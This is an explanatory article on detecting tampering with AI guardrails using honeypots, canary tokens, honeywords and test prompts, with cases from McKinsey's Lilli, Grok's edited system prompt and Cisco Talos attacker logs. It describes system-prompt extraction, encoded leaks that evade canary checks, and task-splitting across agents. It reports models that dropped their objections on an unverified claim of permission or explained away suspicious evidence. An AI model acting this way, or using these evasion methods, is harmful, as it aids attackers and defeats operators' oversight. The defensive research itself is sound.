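# Honeypots and canary prompts for detecting tampering with AI guardrails

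## What are AI guardrails, and what can deception add to their defence?

AI guardrails are the instructions, filters and training that limit what a deployed artificial intelligence model accepts or produces. A bank uses them to keep its chatbot from giving medical advice, and the model's developer uses them to keep it from explaining how to build a weapon. Most guardrails apply to large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting how a text continues. Because a guardrail keeps users from something the operator wants to withhold, some people test it, try to get round it or try to change it.

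Deception technology is a branch of computer security in which defenders plant fake machines, files or passwords that trigger an alarm when someone touches them. Defenders have used it on ordinary computer networks since the 1980s. It may also alert an operator that somebody is testing or altering an AI system's guardrails when the ordinary records show nothing odd.

### The guardrails that one request meets

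Suppose a furniture shop (the operator) runs a customer-service chatbot on a model that it rents from an AI company (the provider). A customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg and asks for a refund.

The shop's software usually passes this message through an input filter first. This is a kind of safety filter, a separate classifier or set of rules that checks a model's inputs or outputs. A crude input filter searches for banned words. A better one uses a small model to estimate how likely the text is to be abusive or dangerous, or to contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes the main model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the software blocks the message. An outside vendor often builds and owns the classifier, but the shop's administrators typically set the threshold in a configuration file or web console.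 Someone who raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the filter nearly useless, even though it is still running.

The software then puts the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, in front of the customer's message. These instructions might tell the chatbot to answer questions about orders, to promise no refund above £200 and not to discuss competitors. The prompt is ordinary text, usually stored in the application's code, a settings file or a database. Anyone who can edit that file or database can change how the chatbot behaves from the next request onwards without altering the model. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, had prompts that outsiders could overwrite.

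The next guardrail is the model itself, which the developer has trained on examples and feedback to refuse certain requests whatever the system prompt contains. These refusals result from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and aren't stored as readable rules. The provider keeps the weights and can replace them with a new version. Many providers also sell fine-tuning, extra training on a customer's own examples, which changes the weights of that customer's copy. An operator who downloads an openly available model and runs it in-house can change anything in it.

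Last, an output filter checks the draft reply and might block it if it contains another customer's address. It is owned and stored in much the same way as the input filter. Both filters have the further weakness that the shop's own code controls whether text passes through them, so a programmer can remove either one by deleting a line.

The customer's answer also depends on parts of the system that are not usually considered guardrails. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) recommends recording four things for every release: the prompt version, the model, the date of the document index that the chatbot searches, and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the content) of the definitions of the tools it can call. A change to any one of these can alter the chatbot's behaviour, and teams that test a new prompt in isolation often discover the fault only in live use. This is one engineer's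 advice, not a survey, but it fits what researchers report from the provider's side. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, model updates go largely unmonitored in practice because existing methods of auditing a rented model cost too much to run regularly.

### Probing and alteration

Probing means sending inputs to learn what a guardrail contains or where it fails, without changing it. Alteration means changing the guardrail's text, settings, code or model weights. Either counts as tampering when the person has no right to do it, but a tester the shop has hired is allowed to do both.

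Probing leaves traces in conversations, such as a request to repeat the system prompt or forty rewordings of one forbidden question. An operator can find these traces only by keeping the conversations. Krebs on Security's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) describes intruders who used several organisations' Amazon cloud accounts to run their own chatbots. None of the victims had switched on full logging, and by default the logs of Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, left out prompts and outputs. Even a complete log may not help much, since probing can look harmless. Enterprise Security Tech, a trade site, reports a campaign in which scanners sent "hi", trivia questions and empty prompts to exposed AI services simply to identify which model answered.

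A successful prompt injection is also recorded in the conversation log. It overrides the operator's instructions for one exchange but does not change the stored system prompt.

An operator can detect an edited system prompt by comparing it with the approved copy, and may find a changed threshold in the console's history. Changed weights are harder to notice. An operator who holds the weights can compare hashes, but one who rents the model can only study its behaviour, which may not reveal the change until later. *CANARY* (2026), a method for auditing fine-tuned models, examines a model's internal activity. Its developers report that it detected harmful fine-tuning when 1% of the training data was contaminated, 7.5 times lower than the level at which any output-based method succeeded. If that result holds outside their tests, a shop could read every reply its chatbot gives and still miss a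 lightly corrupted model.

### Why a touch on a decoy carries information

Tampering with AI guardrails is hard to distinguish from legitimate activity, because customers ask strange questions for innocent reasons and employees edit prompts as part of their jobs. Deception technology addresses this problem by adding an object that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defined a honeypot as an "information system resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". In practice, defenders set up a decoy system, or a decoy conversation in the case of AI, and monitor it for attacks. Any contact with the decoy is suspect because it has no customers and isn't used for real work.

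Decoys can help because harmless requests rarely trigger them. In an invented example, a chatbot handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 90 of the hostile requests and has a false positive rate (the share of harmless events that raise an alert) of 1%, so it also flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. A decoy that only five of the hostile requests touch, and that one harmless request in a million touches by accident, would produce about six alerts a day, five of them real. The decoy catches far fewer hostile requests than the filter, but staff can investigate every alert it raises.

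This advantage depends on innocent contact with the decoy being as rare as one in a million. If a search crawler, a backup program or a curious customer can easily reach the decoy, most of the advantage is lost. Contact also doesn't establish a motive. In a 2003 essay on the website of the security company Symantec, Spitzner noted that an employee who copies a fake research plan may be a thief or may be confused, and the employer needs other evidence to tell which.

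### From fake machines to fake passwords

Defenders used deception before companies sold it as a product. Tracebit's *Deception Technology*, a guide from a company that sells decoys, begins its history in 1986, when Clifford Stoll, a systems administrator at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, planted fake files to keep an intruder connected long enough to trace him. Fred Cohen, a computer security specialist, later built deception into a free software package. Tracebit dates the package to 1997, but Cohen (1998) announced it in *The Deception ToolKit* in March 1998. It made a computer appear to have many well-known vulnerabilities and responded to each attack as a vulnerable machine would. An attacker might obtain a fake password file and spend hours trying to crack it, while the software recorded every entry he made. Cohen predicted that wide adoption would force attackers to work 100 times as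 hard, but his announcement contains no measurements to support that.

By 2003 Spitzner was classifying honeypots by how much they allowed an attacker to do. Low-interaction honeypots imitate a service with scripted responses. They are cheap and fairly safe, but a skilled attacker eventually recognises them. High-interaction honeypots are real machines running real software. They yield much more information, but an intruder who takes one over can use it to attack other systems. Lenny Zeltser recalls in *Reflections Upon Deception-Based Security Tactics* that support costs, risk and low perceived value kept honeypots off most production networks for years.

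A honeytoken is a lighter form of honeypot, a planted item such as a record or login rather than a computer. Augusto Paes de Barros proposed the word in February 2003 in a discussion among intrusion-detection specialists, which Spitzner (2003), in *HoneyTokens*, forwarded to the honeypot mailing list. In Spitzner's example for Symantec, a hospital adds a medical record for a non-existent patient named John F. Kennedy to its database, and any employee who opens it has probably been snooping. Tokens can also show where a leak occurred. If each executive's mailbox contains a different fake login, the login that someone tries identifies the mailbox that person has read. Most defenders now call honeytokens canary tokens, a name that spread after Thinkst launched canarytokens.org in 2015. TechTarget's *How honey tokens support cyber deception strategies* treats the two terms as synonyms. A canary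 token is a unique planted string, link or credential with no legitimate use, so its appearance or use is a warning.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) applies the same idea to stolen passwords. A website normally stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A thief who steals the file can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. This often works because most people choose weak passwords. The thief then logs in as the user, and the login looks normal.

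Juels and Rivest proposed storing *k* hashes for each user and recommended *k* = 20. One hash is of the real password, and the other 19 are of honeywords, which are invented passwords that look similar. For the password BG+7y45, the software might create the honeywords BG+7q03 and BG+7m55 by replacing the last three characters with random ones of the same type. A separate, hardened computer called the honeychecker stores only the position of each user's real password in the list.

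When somebody tries to log in, the website hashes the password they typed and searches the user's list for a match. If it finds none, it refuses the login as an ordinary mistake. If it finds one at position *j*, it sends *j* to the honeychecker, which compares it with the stored position. A mismatch means somebody has entered a honeyword. The user has never seen the honeywords, so it most likely came from the stolen file, and the honeychecker raises an alarm.

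A thief who has cracked all 20 hashes must still choose one. If nothing tells the words apart, the thief has a 1/20, or 5%, chance of choosing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. Juels and Rivest call a method of making honeywords "ε-flat" if ε is the best chance that any attacker can achieve; the ideal is ε = 1/*k*. Real methods can fall well short of this. For example, anyone can spot the human choice among 57\*flavors, 57\*flavrbn and 57\*flavctz. The thief's best strategy is to pick the word *x* with the highest ratio *U*(*x*)/*G*(*x*), where *U* is the probability that a person would choose it and *G* the probability that the software would generate it. Poor decoys may still help against large-scale theft. Juels and Rivest suggest that even a 25% chance of detection could suffice. If each account independently carries that risk, a thief who tries ten has only about a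 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of avoiding every alarm.

The scheme has weaknesses that also arise with guardrails. A prankster who knows a user's real password can guess a honeyword and cause a false alarm; if the software varies only two digits, each guess succeeds about 19% of the time. A thief can also try the stolen words on another website, where a honeyword raises no alarm. Juels and Rivest assume that the intruder steals the file and leaves, and they list defending against one who stays and rewrites the login code as an open problem. This matters more for a chatbot, because such rewriting is part of what its operator hopes to detect. Their use of a second computer, the honeychecker, transfers better to chatbots. Someone who steals its database learns only a list of positions, which leaves the website no less secure than it was before it had honeywords. A chatbot's operator can likewise keep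 the record of which objects are decoys away from the system that an intruder might enter.

### Two meanings of "canary prompt"

Writers on AI security use "canary prompt" for two different devices. The first is a seeded prompt, which contains a canary token and is sent to find out who reads it. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes an experiment by the cybersecurity firm Dragos, whose researchers sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing unique links and credentials. No legitimate system would use these, so any attempt to do so meant that someone had seen the prompt. The warning comes from outside the conversation, sometimes months later, and doesn't depend on the model's reply. An operator can also hide a token in a chatbot's system prompt and search the replies for it, an approach that *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025)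 tested.

The second device is a test prompt, a fixed prompt with a known normal response. An operator sends it repeatedly and treats a change in the reply as evidence that the system has changed. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses test prompts to look for sleeper agents, which are models with hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. The researchers record four normal answers to each of ten questions, such as "What is 2+2?" They later insert two of the questions into each prompt they are checking, and software flags the reply if its answers are too far in meaning from even the nearest recorded ones.

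The terminology is inconsistent. Dragos calls its prompts "seeded test prompts", which combines both terms, and software engineers use "canary" in a third sense, to mean releasing a new version to a small share of users before everyone else.

An operator can trust an alert from a seeded prompt more than one from a test prompt, because a seeded prompt follows the decoy principle that nobody has a reason to use the token. The reply to a test prompt can change for innocent reasons, such as a routine update by the provider or the randomness with which models choose words, so operators must measure its false positive rate. Like honeywords, test prompts also have to resemble the real items around them. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tried questions generated from a secret key, so that an attacker could not calculate which sessions contained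 one. A simple attacker program still identified between 38% and 60% of them, because short factual questions stood out from the rest of the session.

### What a decoy misses

Spitzner put "limited view" first among the disadvantages of honeypots, meaning that they capture only activity that directly interacts with them. Suppose the furniture shop plants a fake system prompt in its code repository, with an alarm that goes off when someone opens it. The alarm won't go off if an intruder with a stolen administrator's login edits the real system prompt two folders away and raises the filter's threshold, or if a customer probes the live chatbot. In the invented figures above, 95 of the 100 hostile requests never touched the decoy. A week without alerts is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the guardrails, unless the shop can estimate what share of intruders would have come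 across the decoy.

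## How are guardrails probed and altered in practice?

Before placing decoys, an operator has to know which routes an attacker might take. Attackers can reach a chatbot's guardrails by six routes, which differ in the access they require and the traces they leave.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Trace left | Decoy or test that could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages | A public chat window or an ordinary account | The conversation log, if the operator keeps one | A canary token in the system prompt that turns up in a reply; a decoy chatbot that no customer has reason to use |
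| Injected documents | A way to put text where the model will read it, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded file | The document, and a log of what the model did after reading it | A fake tool or login that no honest task calls for |
| The store of prompts and settings | Write access to a database, settings file or web console | The database's audit log, the version history, or a difference from the approved copy | A fake prompt or administrator's login stored beside the real ones |
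| Insiders | An employee's own login | An edit under the employee's name, unless the employee gets round the review process | A fake file that no job requires anyone to open; test prompts sent to the live chatbot |
| Model weights | Write access to the weights, or a way to add to the fine-tuning data | A changed hash if the operator holds the weights, otherwise only changed behaviour | A fake login to the store of weights; test prompts |
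| The supplier or host | Control of the company that supplies the model or carries its traffic | Often nothing that the operator can see | Seeded prompts for a host that reads the traffic; test prompts for one that changes the model |

Test prompts appear in three rows of the table because some tampering routes offer few places to plant a decoy. For example, an employee who edits the real prompt with her own login has no reason to touch a fake one.

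Attackers can also combine methods of tampering. They have put hidden behaviour into downloadable models, according to a Cisco Talos warning reported by the trade site Channel Post MEA. If an operator installs such a model and checks its hash, the hash will match the supplier's because the model was altered before the supplier's hash was computed.

### McKinsey's Lilli, where a rewrite was possible

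McKinsey introduced Lilli, a chatbot for its staff, in 2023. Lilli uses the firm's research to answer questions and helps consultants with client work. More than 70% of the firm used it, sending over 500,000 prompts a month, according to *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. On 28 February 2026, CodeWall directed its AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own steps, at Lilli without giving the agent a login.

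The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli's software accepted requests. Twenty-two required no login. One of those had a SQL injection flaw, a type known since the 1990s that lets part of a visitor's request run as a database command. CodeWall writes that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database, including 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts.

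McKinsey kept Lilli's system prompts in the same database. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have replaced them with one command, and consultants might then have relied on doctored financial advice from a tool they trusted. Neither CodeWall nor McKinsey has reported that anyone rewrote the prompts, and CodeWall says it limited its own access to what it needed to confirm each flaw.

The number of prompts at risk is less certain than later accounts suggest. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), a business-school commentary, says an attacker could rewrite 95 system prompts. CodeWall itself reported 95 "configs across 12 model types", which combines prompts with model settings. CodeWall also lists these configs among the things the agent found beyond the database, and doesn't say how many were prompts that the flaw left open to editing.

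CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. By its timeline, McKinsey closed the unprotected endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published on 9 March. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms that a researcher had reported a vulnerability and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention system prompts, so it neither confirms nor disputes the claim most relevant to guardrails.

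Outsiders can't check that claim either. Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, points out that CodeWall published no screenshots, no hashes and none of the requests its agent sent. The large figures might count records that the agent retrieved, or they might be totals that it read off the database. Kiledjian, a security analyst with no inside knowledge of the case, also questions the two hours, because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow. D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, likewise notes that the missing requests leave the public record without independent proof. (He co-founded a company that makes AI testing tools, and CodeWall was looking for customers when it published.)

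The flaw seems real, since McKinsey acknowledged and repaired it, and Kiledjian finds the described attack technically sound. The rest has some indirect support. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team proofread and amended the post before agreeing a publication date. If he is right, McKinsey could have removed the claim about its prompts if it was false, but left it in. However, this relies on Price's word, and McKinsey's reply to the same outlet doesn't address it.

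CodeWall also claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, and he is surely right, since a database can record every edit. Wharton recommends version histories, integrity checks and audit trails for prompts, so that a company can detect and undo unauthorised changes. There is no public record of what traces Lilli's database kept. But both companies say McKinsey learned of the flaw from CodeWall, and neither mentions an alarm going off while the agent was at work.

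A decoy might have helped here, such as a fake system prompt stored among McKinsey's real ones, with a login for a service that nobody used. An intruder who read the prompts and tried the login would have set off an alarm, but the decoy would not have detected someone who only overwrote a real prompt and left.

### Grok's system prompt, where alteration happened

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on the social network X. Twice in 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without the company's approval.

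VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reports that in February a user of X posted screenshots of a new instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore all sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had thought the edit would help and had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin saw the episode as a success for openness, because xAI let users see Grok's prompt and they had found the problem.

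The second change took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, video games and a television service. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the pattern, on the same day. Nearly two days after the edit, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI didn't name the person responsible or say outright that it was an insider, but its promise to stop employees from editing the prompt without review implies that it was.

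Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, inferred from Grok's replies alone that somebody had probably written a response into the system. When she sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, she received an answer about South African farmers. She explains in Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* that chatbot replies normally vary a good deal, but these made nearly identical points whatever the question. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports Grok's own account, which deserves little weight because language models readily produce unfounded explanations of their own behaviour.

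Golbeck had in effect used a test prompt. If xAI had regularly sent almost any harmless question and compared the replies, it would have detected the May change within minutes. Golbeck suspected that whoever edited the prompt had made a mistake, and that the response appeared far more often than intended. The February instruction affected only questions about who spreads misinformation, so a test prompt such as "What is 2+2?" would have returned its usual answer. People found that instruction by reading the system prompt. A planted decoy would probably not have detected either edit.

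After the May incident, xAI made three promises, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, because the person responsible had circumvented the existing process. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

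xAI kept the first promise at least in part. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November 2025 that the company was regularly releasing the prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading systems. But a published prompt is useful for detection only if it is the one in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed a line in the system prompt. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, looked for that line in the published history and didn't find it. Willison, a software developer, attributed such gaps to a manual publishing process and urged xAI to update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

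Even an accurate copy of the public prompt wouldn't show changes made elsewhere in the system. The Decoder reports that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and misinformation stayed milder than before. Tests in April found the same, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other adjustment on xAI's servers, but this is a guess that the public prompt can't confirm or rule out.

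### What attackers typed

The best recent evidence on probing through user messages comes from attackers' own prompt logs. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save these logs on the machine that runs them. Some criminals exposed their logs online by mistake, a researcher told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, collected the exposed logs and published its analysis on 4 August 2026.

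Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, a programme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. The models usually didn't ask for proof. The paper reports no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery.

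In one set of logs, a man who ran a bulk-mail business asked a model whether he could legally send millions of people notices about accounts on his website. The model objected that many of them had never signed up, and called the plan close to phishing. After he replied that the addresses belonged to former users of the site, the model withdrew its objection. It also offered an innocent explanation for the file names, which suggested that the addresses belonged to other companies' customers.

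Another user wrote a claim of permission into the assistant's memory, a set of notes that the software gives the model at the start of each session. The claim persists across sessions, as an altered guardrail would, but it is still the user's own input and leaves the provider's training and filters unchanged.

The guardrails sometimes worked. In several conversations the model would not test a company's systems without written authorisation, and in others it refused particular steps. Often the refusal came late or barely hindered the attacker. One man was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, and the model began to resist only after it had written the basic version. Another user switched from a model that refused to an uncensored one, which has no such safeguards.

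Cisco Talos concludes that guardrails gave little protection. Its evidence supports this for the cases it describes, but doesn't show how often guardrails failed, because the analysis doesn't give the total number of logs or compare the number of refusals with the number of successes. The sample also consists only of people who left their files open to the internet. More careful attackers may use subtler methods, or may have found such methods unnecessary.

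### Why hostile requests look ordinary

The same logs include a user who was probably honest. He had a list of the systems that a client allowed him to test, the systems he had to leave alone, and the payment for each kind of flaw. The model helped him record more than 40 findings, and Cisco Talos judged the work legitimate. In other cases, its analysts couldn't tell whether a user was working for a client or had made the client up, even though they had the files and plenty of time. A filter that must classify a single message in a fraction of a second is unlikely to do better.

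A claim to have permission for security testing is useful as a warning only if criminals make it more often than honest testers, who have every reason to mention their permission. Suppose 1,000 people a day ask a model for help with security testing, and 20 of them are criminals. If 60% of the criminals and 60% of the honest users claim to have permission, a filter that flags the claim will flag 600 people, of whom 12 are criminals. That is 2%, the same share as before filtering.

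Stricter guardrails would stop more criminals but also obstruct more defenders. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a "safety penalty" and gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. While the company was dealing with a breach in July 2026, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. Nick Biasini of Talos told IT Brew that he struggled to see how to support legitimate testers while keeping criminals from doing the same things.

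Attackers can also spread a task over many requests. Hephaestus, an automated attack toolkit, divided the work among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow job, so that no single request resembled an attack. Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model refused. A provider would have to connect requests across sessions, and perhaps accounts, to notice such a campaign.

Detection is easier when an attacker has to use something besides the chat window. Axios reports that some of the people in the Talos logs appeared to be using AI accounts and access keys stolen from companies. A fake key placed among the real ones could expose such a thief even if the prompt looked harmless. Biasini recommends decoys for companies that expect attackers to send AI agents into their networks. One of his suggestions, in IT Brew, is to redirect all traffic for unused internal addresses to a single monitored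 location. This would reveal an agent that scans the network, but not a person at home who types a false claim of permission into a public chatbot.

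## Can a planted string reveal that a system prompt has leaked?

An attacker can probe a chatbot by making it recite its system prompt, to learn what rules he has to get around. To detect this, an operator can plant a canary token in the prompt and search the chatbot's output for it. If the model copies out its instructions, the token should appear with them, but it almost never did in a test of two open-source programs that work this way.

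### How the check works

When a customer opens a conversation with the furniture shop, the shop's software generates a random string such as 7f3a09c41be8d265, adds it to the system prompt alongside the refund rules, and records which conversation received it. Before the customer sees each reply, the software searches it for the string.

The search for the planted string should also cover tool calls, which are requests from the model to another program, for instance to send an email or open a web address. A hidden instruction in a document could make the model email its system prompt to a stranger, and the customer would see nothing unusual on the screen.

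If the software finds the string, it withholds the reply or tool call, saves the conversation for staff and replaces the string, because an outsider may have seen it. The shop should keep the old string on file so that, if its system prompt later turns up on a public website with that string inside, it can tell which conversation the prompt came from.

Blocking is harder when the chatbot displays its reply as the model writes it. The software can hold back the latest 15 characters so that a 16-character token never appears in full, but by the time it detects the token, the customer has read everything before it. If the token is at the end of the system prompt, the software may detect the leak only after displaying the rest of the prompt.

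The token will almost never appear by chance. Each hexadecimal character has 16 possible values (0 to 9 and a to f), so a string of 16 has 16¹⁶ = 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible values. In a reply of 2,000 characters, a run of 16 can begin in 1,985 places, which makes about 2 × 10¹² places in a billion replies. The expected number of accidental matches is therefore at most

(2 × 10¹²) / (1.8 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁷,

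or about one ten-millionth of a match. The true figure is lower still, because a run that includes a space or a letter after f can't match. Shorter tokens are riskier. With eight characters the same upper limit is about 460 matches, and a chatbot whose replies are full of order codes or file hashes would come closer to it than one that writes ordinary prose.

Most false alarms would come from the model's behaviour. If a customer innocently asks what the chatbot is for, it may quote its instructions, including the token. If every conversation shares one token, anyone who learns it can also set off the alarm by asking the chatbot to repeat it, just as someone who guesses a honeyword can trigger a false alarm. Giving each conversation its own token prevents this, because a token stolen from one conversation won't set off the alarm in another.

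### Leaks that leave the token behind

An exact search for the token misses any leak that doesn't reproduce it exactly. If the chatbot tells a customer that it can't promise a refund above £200, it has paraphrased one of its rules without including the token. A French translation of the whole system prompt might or might not keep the token. A customer who asks only about refunds may get two sentences copied word for word from a part of the prompt that contains no token. Spreading several tokens through the prompt would catch more of these partial copies, but not paraphrases. If the model encodes its reply, it changes the token too. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* concludes that encoded leaks evade any check that expects plain text, and that a filter would struggle to anticipate every encoding a capable model can produce.

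The same study found that the token can go missing even when the model copies its instructions in plain English. It compared three open-source prompt injection detectors. Vigil and Rebuff each combine a canary check with several other checks, while LLM Guard relies on a single classifier. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to build a chatbot that answered questions about stored documents, then wrote requests designed to extract its system prompt. They kept only requests that worked reliably, collecting 1,000 in each of 11 classes, and added 1,000 harmless prompts. Since all 11,000 hostile requests had extracted the instructions, a sound canary check should have caught nearly all of them.

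Vigil's canary check caught none. Rebuff's caught no more than 1% of any class.

Vigil and Rebuff both put the token at the start of the system prompt, and when the model revealed the prompt, it began with the text after the token. The researchers suppose that the model, when asked for its "instructions" or "initial prompt", did not treat an odd string as part of them. When they moved the token between two sentences, Vigil's check still caught no leaks and Rebuff's caught very few. Vigil encloses its token in punctuation that resembles code comment markers. After questioning the model by hand, the researchers concluded that it was treating the token as a comment and leaving it out.

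Detection improved when the researchers told the model about the token. They added a line to the end of Rebuff's system prompt that called the token a secret and instructed the model to include it only when somebody asked for its instructions. Average detection rose to 72%, with rates ranging from 41% for direct requests without any trickery to 94% for the class that was easiest to catch.

In the original design, a thief who copied the text was meant to copy the token too, without noticing, however the model interpreted the request. With this repair, the token appears only if the model recognises a request for its instructions and then obeys a rule about how to answer. A prompt injection might therefore suppress the token just as it defeats the rest of the system prompt.

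The study doesn't give a false positive rate for the repaired canary check, but its other figures allow an estimate. Rebuff raises an alert if any of its four checks does, and with the repaired canary it flagged 34 of the 1,000 harmless prompts. The other three checks, tested separately, flagged 21, 7 and 0, which is at most 28 together, so the canary check must have flagged at least six. The researchers also tested a combination of Vigil and Rebuff checks that alerted whenever the repaired canary did. It flagged 16 harmless prompts, so the canary check flagged at most 16. If the settings were the same throughout, the canary's false positive rate was between 0.6% and 1.6%. At a million harmless messages a day, that means at least 6,000 false alerts.

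The programs' other checks caught most of the hostile requests. They read the incoming message, so they can stop a request before the model answers it. LLM Guard caught 99.9% of the hostile requests and flagged 12.7% of the harmless prompts. Vigil caught 83.8% and flagged no harmless prompts, with no contribution from its canary. Rebuff caught 98.1% and flagged 3.4%, although this result includes the repaired canary and a correction to how another check handled errors. A specially written request could completely evade the Rebuff check that uses a second language model as a judge.

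All the canary results come from one chatbot with a short system prompt, running on a model that is now several generations old. When the researchers sent the same 11,000 requests to two newer models, about 2% extracted the system prompt from GPT-4o and about 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had selected the requests for their success against GPT-3.5-turbo, so the lower figures don't show how the newer models would fare against requests written for them. The study also didn't test whether a newer model includes the token when it copies its instructions. An operator can test this by asking its own chatbot for the system prompt a hundred times and counting how many of the copies contain the token.

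Another option is to search replies for sentences from the system prompt itself. This takes more computing power and still misses paraphrases, but it doesn't depend on the model including a strange string.

### Measuring how far a reply depends on the prompt

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2025) detects leaks with a statistical test instead of a planted string. The test uses the probabilities from which a language model selects each word or word fragment. When the model is copying its system prompt, the words it selects tend to have high probabilities, because the prompt usually makes the next word easy to predict.

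The software takes the logarithm of each chosen word's probability and averages these over the reply:

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ log Pr(*wᵢ* | *p*, *q*, *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁)

Here *n* is the number of words, *p* is the system prompt, *q* is the user's message and *wᵢ* is the *i*th word of the reply. The closer *M* is to zero, the more predictable the reply was.

Before the chatbot goes into service, the operator collects two sets of sample replies. For the first, the model has the system prompt and receives a request to translate its instructions into many languages, so the replies leak the prompt. For the second, the model answers an unrelated question without the system prompt, so there is nothing to leak. The software calculates *M* for every sample and fits a bell curve to each set. When a real reply arrives, it compares the heights of the two curves at that reply's score:

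Λ = *g*leak(*M*) / *g*none(*M*)

A large Λ means that the score is more typical of a leak. The software passes the reply only if Λ is below a threshold *c*, which the operator sets by choosing α, the share of leaks they are willing to miss. Jiang and colleagues normally use α = 0.05. They call a missed leak a "false positive" because their test starts from the assumption that a reply leaks. A theorem that Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 implies that no other test with the same α passes a larger share of the safe replies. The theorem assumes the two distributions are known exactly, but PromptKeeper approximates them with bell curves for a single average.

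Suppose, with invented figures, that leaked replies score −0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that replies written without the prompt score −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of 82% and 45% per word. A new reply scores −0.3. The leak curve has a height of 2.42 at that point and the other curve 0.088, so Λ is about 28. With α = 0.05 the threshold *c* is about 5.5, so the software treats the reply as a leak. At this setting it misses 5% of leaks and wrongly flags about 1.5% of replies written without the prompt. If the operator reduces missed leaks to 1%, the software wrongly flags about 3.3%.

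The distinction is less clear in deployed chatbots, because every useful reply depends to some extent on the system prompt. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a competitor has revealed something about its instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat "zero leakage" as a reference point rather than a goal a working chatbot could reach. The 5% figure also applies only to leaks like those in the first sample set, which reproduce the instructions in one language or another. A reply that only hints at a rule may score differently.

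Jiang and colleagues show that visibly refusing to answer after the software finds a leak can itself disclose the prompt. In their example, an assistant that drafts emails has a system prompt limiting each draft to 100 words. An attacker repeatedly asks it to repeat a sentence that states a word limit, changing the number each time. The service repeats the sentence unless the number is close to 100, in which case it blocks the sentence for resembling the system prompt. The attacker learns the limit from the pattern of refusals. The refusals revealed the limit at every setting of α that the researchers tried.

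Nobody could guess a random 64-bit canary token this way. But an attacker still learns from a visible block that his request nearly worked and that the operator is watching for something in the output, so he knows to ask for the prompt in another form.

PromptKeeper instead discards the leaking reply and generates another with a dummy prompt, so the attacker receives an ordinary answer. The dummy prompt has the same length and language as the real one but contains only general instructions. In the email example, the service repeats the sentence whatever number it contains, so the attacker can't tell a right guess from a wrong one. Software can also switch to the dummy prompt partway through a reply already appearing on the screen.

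Jiang and colleagues accept that such a reply follows the operator's instructions less closely. This could be a serious drawback for guardrails. If the furniture shop's refund limit is in the real system prompt but not in the dummy, a customer who triggers the leak detector gets an answer from a chatbot that has no refund limit. The shop would have to enforce the limit elsewhere or copy it into the dummy, where it could leak.

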